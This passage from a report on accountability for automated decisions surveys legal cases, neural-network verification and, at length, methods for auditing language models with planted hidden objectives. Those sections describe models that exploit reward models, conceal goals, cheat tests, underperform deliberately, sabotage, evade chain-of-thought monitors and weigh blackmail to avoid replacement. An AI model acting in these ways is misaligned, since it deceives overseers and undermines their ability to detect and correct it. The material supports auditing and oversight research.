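Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, mostly from the United States. He compared the results for people who did and didn't obtain evidence about the system. Success meant a judgment or regulatory finding in their favour, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
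|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 resolved cases with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with one of the 11 without. That one concerned unemployment benefits in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

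He doesn't claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may give up before a court decides. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Government agencies and large advocacy groups had access in every resolved case, and they would probably win more often anyway.

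Stewart's classification of the cases is also a problem. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim stayed general. But a specific claim is more likely to succeed regardless of the evidence behind it, so this rule builds some of the result into the categories. He classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he made the same decision about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would classify them the same way.

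The main text describes three cases, including one about the property company Redfin, as failures despite access, but the appendix lists all three under no access. Counting from the appendix gives one success in 14 instead of one in 11. Some of the successes also weren't challenges to a decision about a particular person. One is Amazon's internal decision to abandon a hiring tool, and another is a US regulator's action against a company that falsely advertised a "robot lawyer".

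The survey is therefore weak evidence that a right to test would help people win. The argument for such a right rests more on fairness, since a person who can't examine the evidence against her has little chance of showing it is wrong.

### Cheating and trade secrets

A lender might fear that applicants would use the tests to find out which lies work. Stewart replies, correctly, that 50 queries can cover less than 1% of a complicated system's possible inputs, but an applicant doesn't need to map the whole system. If income can be anything up to €100,000, she can find the exact cut-off with 17 of her 50 queries by halving the range each time.

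The risk that applicants will give false answers to get approved depends on whether the organisation can check them. A lender can ask for payslips, so knowing the income cut-off won't help an applicant who earns too little. The risk is greater if the form asks how she plans to spend the money, which is harder to check. A counterfactual explanation carries some of this risk because it may state the cut-off.

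Stewart also points to fair housing testing in the United States, where matched pairs of testers have applied for homes since 1968 to expose discrimination, without the widespread gaming that people predicted. But the testers are usually trained, and they aren't trying to get the home.

People who pool their queries pose a greater risk to trade secrets. A thousand rejected applicants with 50 queries each could collect 50,000 scored examples, which a competitor might use to train an imitation of a simple scoring model. Stewart rates the risk from coordinated users as medium to high, and proposes that organisations look for suspicious patterns, such as 100 applicants submitting the same sequence of changes. This would catch careless attempts to copy the model, but it could also flag an advice centre that helps many clients run the same legitimate tests.

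The organisation could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as Volkswagen did with its engines. Stewart proposes unannounced official tests, mandatory logs and penalties. A commitment to the model, like the one proposed for the visa lottery, would make it easier to detect a substituted version.

Stewart considers direct testing too dangerous for fraud detection and would allow it only through licensed representatives, after a delay. A mother flagged in Rotterdam would therefore have had fewer rights than someone refused a loan. The restriction seems too broad, because much of what raised her score could not be faked. The city already knew her age and whether she had passed the language exam, so letting her vary those two inputs would have taught her little about how to cheat.

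## A language model trained with a hidden objective

Reading the code that runs a language model reveals almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer. The code converts text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, and converts the result back into text. The answer depends on the numbers in those tables, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. An honest model and a deceptive one can run on identical code and differ only in their parameters.

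Changing the inputs, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, is also harder with a language model. The welfare model had 315 variables, while a language model accepts any text. An examiner who suspects that a model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that it acquired in training and doesn't disclose, has no list of variables to work through.

### What solvers can prove about neural networks

Solvers can prove some things about a neural network's learned numbers, but only for smaller networks and narrower questions. In a common design, each of the network's many units calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Symbolic execution would have to split at every unit, and each split can double the number of paths. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this growth limits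 what SMT solvers can do with neural networks.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that postpones the splits. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it solves the weighted sums first and considers the units' two cases only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of them. Its developers tested it on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could analyse.

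Many newer tools avoid splits by calculating limits on each unit's value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 3 and 5 and b between 0 and 4. The result is between 2 and 10, so it is always positive and the tool needs to consider only one case. If b can be as large as 8, the result can fall to −2, and the tool may have to split.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between such tools. Eleven teams entered, compared with eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the networks in the 2026 contest:

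| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Full-size VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a tool has to prove about it. In some tasks for the largest network, only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. For these, the tool has to prove that the label of one image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. In other tasks, the tool has to check whether an output stays within a range, or whether it rises when an input rises.

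Rounding complicates even these proofs, because most tools treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Earlier rules allowed for small rounding errors, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026.

Language models are far larger. Meta's Llama 3.3, which researchers often use in the experiments below, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the table. Even a much faster solver would still need a specification, and although an examiner can state precisely that a label must not change, nobody knows how to write "this model has no hidden objective" as a formula about inputs and outputs.

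### How researchers planted an objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether examiners could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same model, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and describes its training.

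The planted objective concerns reward models, which companies use in place of human judges to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving better answers.

In the first stage of training, the researchers added invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and disliking answers that recommend seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

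If the model also acts on the remaining five biases, it has learned to pursue whatever reward models score highly, not just to act on the other 47.

When a user asks for an omelette recipe, the model may add chocolate. An examiner can notice this in an ordinary conversation, but she has to find out why the model added it. A model that simply associates recipes with chocolate is odd, but one that adds it to raise its score may do something worse in another situation for the same reason.

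### What the four teams did

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams without telling them about its objective or training. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

The fourth team's failure alone is weak evidence that access made the difference, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later game in which black-box access was also insufficient for identifying models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

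The successful teams searched the training data, analysed the model's internals and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. To search the data, an examiner enters a phrase and the tool returns documents with a similar meaning. She uses them to form a hypothesis that she can test on the model.

Her main difficulty is knowing what to look for. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated examiner only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It did worse with the data from both stages because it mostly searched the second stage, which didn't contain those documents.

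To look inside the model, the teams used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal state into simpler parts. The method has four steps:

1. The examiner records the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.
2. The autoencoder expresses each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary that it learned earlier.
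3. She reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".
4. She looks for features that seem out of place and tests her suspicion in conversation.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated examiner that used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often. The examiner then confirmed this by questioning the model.

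The dictionary contains only what was common in the data used to build it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated examiners succeeded with a dictionary built from the model's own training data, but failed with one built from data that lacked the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

Behavioural probing relies on a gap in the model's training. The model learned to conceal its objective when answering as the assistant, but may be more likely to reveal it in other roles. An examiner can have it write the user's next message instead of a reply, or continue a piece of text outside any conversation. She can also write the first words of an answer and let the model complete it.

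Sheshadri and colleagues show how this can work with a model trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed the bias. When their automated examiner had the model write users' messages, the model wrote some from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The examiner then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

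### Automated examiners

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an automated examiner from a language model and gave it the same task, with tools to converse with the model being examined, search data and inspect that model's internals. The examiner found the objective in 13% of individual runs. It often kept pursuing an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

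Running more copies helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time. But an examiner who doesn't know the objective would have no certain way to tell which of the ten reports, if any, was correct. Anthropic developed the tool on the same game it used for the test, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

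Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, AuditBench, in which Llama 3.3 is trained to act as a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained the model on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

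The examiner, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many such prompts | 53.2% |
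| Completing an answer that the examiner has begun, with many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. This need not contradict the result of the four-team game, because many of these behaviours show up in ordinary answers and the examiner only had to name the behaviour, while the teams had to explain it. The best tool, which has the model continue raw text, also requires more control than many public chat services offer, so ordinary black-box access may not be enough to use it.

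The training method affected the success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger version, which also penalised confessions. Tools for looking inside the model raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group, but slightly reduced success on the models with the stronger training.

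An examiner can miss the right answer even when a tool reveals relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the examiner then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

### False alarms

The AuditBench scores don't show how often the examiner would wrongly flag a harmless model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. A run could also count as successful with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and with a real model someone would have to investigate all ten.

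The attempt to make models more honest often led a model to admit to faults it didn't have, and these false leads took up the examiner's time. A confession is therefore weak evidence if the method used to obtain it also produces confessions from models without the fault.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated examiner identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two benign models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

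### Translating activations into words

Reading the features from a sparse autoencoder is slow, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their version a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under examination:

1. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
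2. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the first for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and improves the second model's reconstructions.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

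If always guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives 30, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

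They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

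Next, they gave the tool to an automated examiner, which investigated the model with the planted objective. The examiner could find the objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the examiner got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder built from general data didn't reliably help.

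The researchers read the activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An outside examiner with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued.

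The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur over several neighbouring words. An examiner can check claims about the text by reading it, but she can't check claims about the model's motives that way.

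*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether these systems reveal when a hint misled the model or when the model silently made something up. Performance on all the tests improved early in training, but on some it later declined.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers an examiner's questions about activations, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 90 hours of computing on an H200 graphics processor. An oracle can also examine adapted copies of the model it was trained for without being retrained.

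*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may appear to read the model's state when it is actually reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good control for a similar tool, using three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies received the same text, but the tool gave a different answer for each, so it must have used more than the text.

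Even when an oracle does read an activation, its answer may be incomplete. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle's answer leaves out, so an answer that doesn't mention a hidden goal is not evidence that there is none. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a test in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasing of a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction, and that a question can suggest a plausible but false answer.

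### Planted goals and accidental ones

All the success rates above come from models with planted goals or behaviours, because researchers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the right answer. Nobody has a collection of models known to have acquired hidden goals by accident.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas an emergent goal might be spread more widely. The Oxford documents also named the planted objective, so an examiner could search for that name. A model that learned to exploit its reward model through trial and error would have no such document in its training data.

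But some planted goals may be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, while a model with an accidental goal might reveal it if asked. The differences within AuditBench suggest that planted goals are neither consistently easier nor consistently harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how readable a planted model is depends strongly on the training method. A tool that finds 80% of goals planted in one way might find very few planted in another.

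Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one accidental behaviour to its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some questions in the training data had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, and they found such examples.

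This is better evidence of practical value than another test on a model with a planted fault, because this fault arose by accident. But the symptom was obvious and the model wasn't concealing anything, so the case shows only that the tool can help explain a known problem, which is easier than discovering one nobody has noticed.

### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to look for a hidden objective is to ask the model about it. Most of the AuditBench models confessed when asked until they were given extra training not to, so asking is a sensible first step, but a denial is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

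*Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes training a model to report its own objectives. The method needs neither the original training data nor access to activations, and it can reveal what an objective is, not just whether one exists. But the training alters the copy of the model being examined, so the examiner should check any objective it reports against the original's behaviour.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is useful only if it includes the considerations that led to the answer. Casper and colleagues, cited in the first section, warned that models' justifications often don't match how they reached their decisions. A small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how this can happen.

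Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. Then they added a line of code to its instructions that awarded points for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number after that. It never mentioned the points, but the descriptions of its activations did. When they edited "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and changed the activations accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often.

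The effect shows that an answer can depend on something the model never mentions, and that an examiner can sometimes confirm this by intervening. Because the effect depended heavily on the exact prompt, it doesn't show how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

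OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. But the system card, the longer safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on the company's standard monitoring tests. The decrease is described as "substantial" in a passage of the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

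OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved less, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could also come from Astra revealing less there.

Researchers had expected this kind of problem. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) also describes a concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. The experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further,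 until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI concludes that examiners need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Reading the model's activations is one candidate, but outside examiners can do that only if the company gives them access.

### Testing a model against written principles

An examiner can also start from what a company says its model should do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, both of which describe the intended behaviour in ordinary language. The examiner picks a principle from one of these documents, writes situations in which the model might violate it, and has a person or another model grade the answers.

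This is easier than searching for an unknown objective because she knows what would count as a violation. Anthropic built an automated tool that designs and runs such tests for any behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, the tool's test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The principles still need interpretation, like the statutes in the third section. A rule against flattery doesn't specify when encouragement becomes flattery, so two examiners could write different tests and reach different verdicts. A company that writes both the principles and the tests can also choose ones that suit it.

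Letting another company choose the tests reduces that problem by making the choice more independent. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. Each company used its own tests, and Anthropic's covered topics including flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. The exercise did not audit either company's models against that company's published principles.

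A check against principles could miss the model's planted objective. The model's reluctance to recommend doctors would violate almost any set of principles, but putting chocolate in a recipe probably wouldn't. An examiner might report the medical advice, and the company might correct it, without anyone discovering that the same objective caused both behaviors. Auditors who look for causes could connect the two, though someone would still have to decide which objectives are acceptable.

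Tests against principles also depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. Like the engine software in the sixth section, a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6's activations. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined. Its written reasoning in one run didn't mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

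They checked 16 kinds of test and counted a conversation as suspicious if any of 50 sampled descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. More than 5% of conversations met that standard in ten of the 16, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Of 50 ordinary programming conversations checked for comparison, two met the standard, and both were about designing tests. The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test, and on the blackmail test the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

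Examiners can use such readings to improve their tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 11 tests to sound more like real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a question from someone who had just made the compound. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

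## Research needed to build usable procedures

In many cases so far, the people who built a method also tested it, often on systems they had made themselves. A court or regulator needs to know whether other people can use the method and how often it gives a wrong answer.

In October 2023, 31 researchers from fields including computing, law and philosophy, among them Kroll, Judson and Merigoux, met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, to discuss accountability for software. In the final session they wrote down open questions and sorted them into groups. *Accountable Software Systems*, by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues, lists the questions without ranking or answering them. Several concern practical needs, such as specifications that a program can check, and tools that experts in law or safety can use themselves.

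### A language for questions

soid lets an examiner build a question from menus, but the researchers designed those menus for simulated driving. For another kind of program, she would have to write the question in Python. Judson and colleagues propose a programming language for counterfactuals that would call soid and use its answers. They think it could also express areas of law that depend on what would otherwise have happened.

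Ordinary language leaves a lot open. Suppose a lawyer asks, "If the red car hadn't been signalling right, would the blue car have waited?" The red car could have signalled left or not at all. A driver who isn't turning may also approach faster, so the lawyer has to decide whether the speed should change too. A language for such questions might make her write:

```
at the moment blue releases its brakes
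change red.signal to any other setting
keep everything else as logged
does blue wait in every case?
```

Existing languages for encoding law mostly state rules. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encode articles of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, where the programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Their tool also generates explanations for its conclusions and can learn rules from past judgments.

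At Dagstuhl, Thomas Hildebrandt described a system in which legal experts draw a law as a graph, then simulate cases to check that the graph means what they intended. Danish public authorities use it widely. This suggests that lawyers can work with a formal notation if they can see its consequences. However, a procedure for handling cases is probably easier to draw than a question about what would have happened.

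Researchers could test a language for questions by giving 20 lawyers and ethicists the same 12 questions in plain English. Some should be ethical, such as whether a smart home would ever leave people inside during a fire. A panel would agree beforehand on what each question means. Each participant would then translate the questions into the new language, and a solver would look for situations in which a participant's version and the panel's give different answers.

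A reasonable target would be for 90% of the 240 versions to match the panel's, and for the writers to correct most of the others once they see a concrete case that goes wrong. That is ambitious, since only about half of the comparable formalizations in Vernie and Grabmair's study were equivalent. A better language won't help if the panel can't agree on what a question means. One Dagstuhl group wanted research on this, to establish what people can and can't formalize.

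### Decimals, chance and deep networks

soid was slowest when the red car's position could take any value in a range. Computers usually store such values as floating-point numbers, which means that they round each result to a fixed number of binary digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. A solver that ignores the rounding may "prove" something false about the program. One that models it exactly has to reason about dozens of bits for every addition.

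Judson and colleagues think that better symbolic execution of floating-point code could greatly reduce the computation needed. They also suggest another way to extract the program's logic, which is to work backwards from a decision to the inputs that produce it. For the faulty benefit program in the first section, working backwards from `pay` would give a single formula covering every household the program pays.

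A tool could compute this formula once and reuse it for every question, whereas soid runs the program symbolically again each time. However, the solver would have to handle a larger formula. Suppose soid takes 150 seconds per question, while the alternative takes 3,000 seconds of preparation and then 50 seconds per question. The alternative is then faster only for more than 30 questions.

A fair comparison would run both methods on the same programs, letting one input vary at first and then adding more. A useful result would be an answer within an hour for a program in actual use when five inputs vary, such as the speeds, distances and angles that matter in a crash.

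If a program makes random choices, a tool may have to answer questions about it with a range of probabilities instead of a yes or no. Suppose the blue car enters the junction in 20% of runs if the red car signals left, and in 60% if it doesn't signal. A tool asked whether the blue car would have waited could report that the probability of entering lies between 20% and 60%. Researchers could check such a tool on small programs whose probabilities they have worked out by hand. It would succeed if its range always contained the true values and extended no more than, say, five percentage points beyond them. A court would still have to decide what probability is high enough to matter.

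For deep neural networks, Judson and colleagues suggest that soid could pass the network to a specialised solver and still analyse the surrounding code itself. The researchers should test this by retraining the three cars from the junction with deep networks of increasing size and asking the same questions. The test would succeed if the answers still distinguished the cars with networks as large as those manufacturers use. The researchers should also run each program on thousands of random inputs from the range in question, because a single result that contradicts a proof would expose an error in the tool.

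Examiners cannot yet prove properties of a large language model, so they have to test individual counterfactuals. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does this for legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case fixed, replacing the legal authority the model is asked about with an unrelated one, and checking whether the verdict changes. It also reads the model's internal state at the end of each sentence to track how the decision develops.

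Suppose a model outputs "breach" when asked whether a company broke a delivery clause, and again when asked about an unrelated confidentiality clause. The verdict probably didn't depend on the clause. But if the model outputs "no breach" both times, both verdicts may be correct, so the test is most informative when the correct verdict differs between the two clauses.

Judson and colleagues also want soid to help choose the questions. After several queries, it could look for situations that keep recurring in the program's logic and suggest a question about them. Researchers could test this by counting the questions examiners need to reach the right conclusion with and without suggestions. The feature would be worthwhile if examiners needed fewer questions and made no more mistakes. However, examiners might all follow the same suggestions and miss the unusual question that would have revealed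 the fault.

### Proof that the evidence is genuine

An examiner also needs proof that she has the program and data that produced the decision. For each decision, the log should contain the time, the output, any random numbers, and commitments to the inputs and the exact version of the program, including components from other suppliers. A Dagstuhl group discussed "software bills of materials", which list these components.

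Each log entry can also contain a hash of the previous entry. If an operator edits Monday's entry on Friday, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. The operator could recompute that hash and all the later ones, but the change would still be detectable if the operator had already sent each day's final hash to a regulator. The hashes don't prevent the operator from recording false data or leaving out a decision. A numbered receipt for each applicant would make omissions easier to prove.

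An independent security team could test the system by attacking it. The operator would make 200 decisions, and the team would tamper with the records of 100 of them by editing inputs, changing times, deleting entries or substituting another version of the program. An examiner who didn't know which records were genuine would then try to reproduce every decision. The system would pass if the examiner reproduced all 100 untouched decisions and detected all 100 attacks. Even then, if the attacks were a random sample, the system could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones, and a real attacker might think of something new.

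The participants at Dagstuhl asked whether it is possible to keep such records without enabling surveillance. A log that can be used to reproduce a car's every decision also reveals where its owner has been. Commitments allow the owner to keep the log encrypted and reveal only the minute before a crash. A second team could try to reconstruct journeys from the published values, and the system would pass if the team did no better than guessing. Legislators would still have to decide who can demand the rest of the log.

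### Test sets with planted faults

To judge a tool, a court needs to know how often the tool finds a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. AuditBench, the set of language models with hidden behaviours, includes no harmless models, so it measures only how often a tool finds faults. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error for a common fairness test that changes the inputs. Tests for other kinds of fault need similar measurements.

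False alarms matter a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 systems have a fault, and a tool detects 90% of faults but also flags 10% of sound systems. On average it will flag 4.5 faulty systems and 9.5 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

A good test set would contain pairs of programs, one sound and one faulty, that differ only in the fault. Researchers could copy faults from real cases, such as the forgotten exception in the French benefits simulator, the step that dropped DNA evidence in New York, or Fiat's 1,600-second timer. The sound versions should include lawful behaviour that looks suspicious, such as a benefit that stops abruptly at an income limit.

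Several people should plant the faults, using different methods. They should keep part of the set secret so that developers can't tune their tools to it. Old versions of real programs with documented errors would add faults that arose by accident.

If a tool raised no false alarms on 60 sound programs, an examiner could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on programs of that kind is below 5%. A tool that also found at least 80% of the faults would be useful for many investigations. Its developers should report results separately for each type of fault, because an average could hide a type that the tool never finds.

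### What regulators ask for

Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, asked practitioners what they need from automated tools that detect deceptive website design, such as false countdown timers. The study did not cover tools that interrogate code. Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people in the EU between January and April 2025. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation.

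The practitioners wanted evidence that a company had violated a particular law, whereas most academic tools only label a design as deceptive. They also needed a "chain of proof" showing how and when the evidence was collected, which a company couldn't successfully challenge. Most of the nine academic tools that Rossi and Parkin reviewed didn't timestamp the data they collected. Several interviewees considered open-source software essential, partly because others can check it. It also saves public bodies a difficult purchasing process.

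None of the nine believed that legal proceedings could rely on automated tools alone. More detections might not lead to more enforcement, because the agencies lack the staff to pursue them. One consumer protection official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

The study also supports examining code, which can show things a screenshot can't, such as whether a countdown timer restarts when it reaches zero. Sometimes the code isn't enough, and an investigator may need the company's inventory records to find out whether a "low stock" message is true.

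These requirements seem likely to apply to code interrogation too, although they came from nine people, recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, who can't represent all European regulators. soid showed that a car would have moved whatever the other car signalled, but someone has to connect that finding to a duty the manufacturer or driver had before it establishes a legal violation.

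### A trial with investigators

Judson and colleagues say that people without technical expertise can use soid through its graphical interface, but the main text of their paper doesn't describe a test with such users. Yu and colleagues surveyed a class about how people perceive counterfactual test cases. The 18 law students who reviewed Catala code and the four teams who examined a language model also provide some evidence about users. But nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned investigators to work with or without a code-interrogation tool.

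Such a trial could use ten decision-making programs, each in a faulty version and a sound one. Some might calculate benefits, while others control simulated vehicles. Eighty investigators would take part, half of them with the tool. Everyone would get the same training in the legal rules, the same code and logs, and the ability to run the program, because otherwise the trial might measure the value of access rather than of the tool.

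Each investigator would examine four programs, two faulty and two sound, for up to four hours each, without knowing how many were faulty. The main outcome would be the share of correct verdicts. A correct verdict would identify the violation in a faulty program and give an input that triggers it, or report no violation in a sound program. Assessors who didn't know which investigators had used the tool would mark the verdicts.

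The necessary sample depends on how much the tool is expected to help. Suppose investigators are right 40% of the time without it (p<sub>1</sub>) and 60% with it (p<sub>2</sub>). For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent verdicts needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)² = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 94

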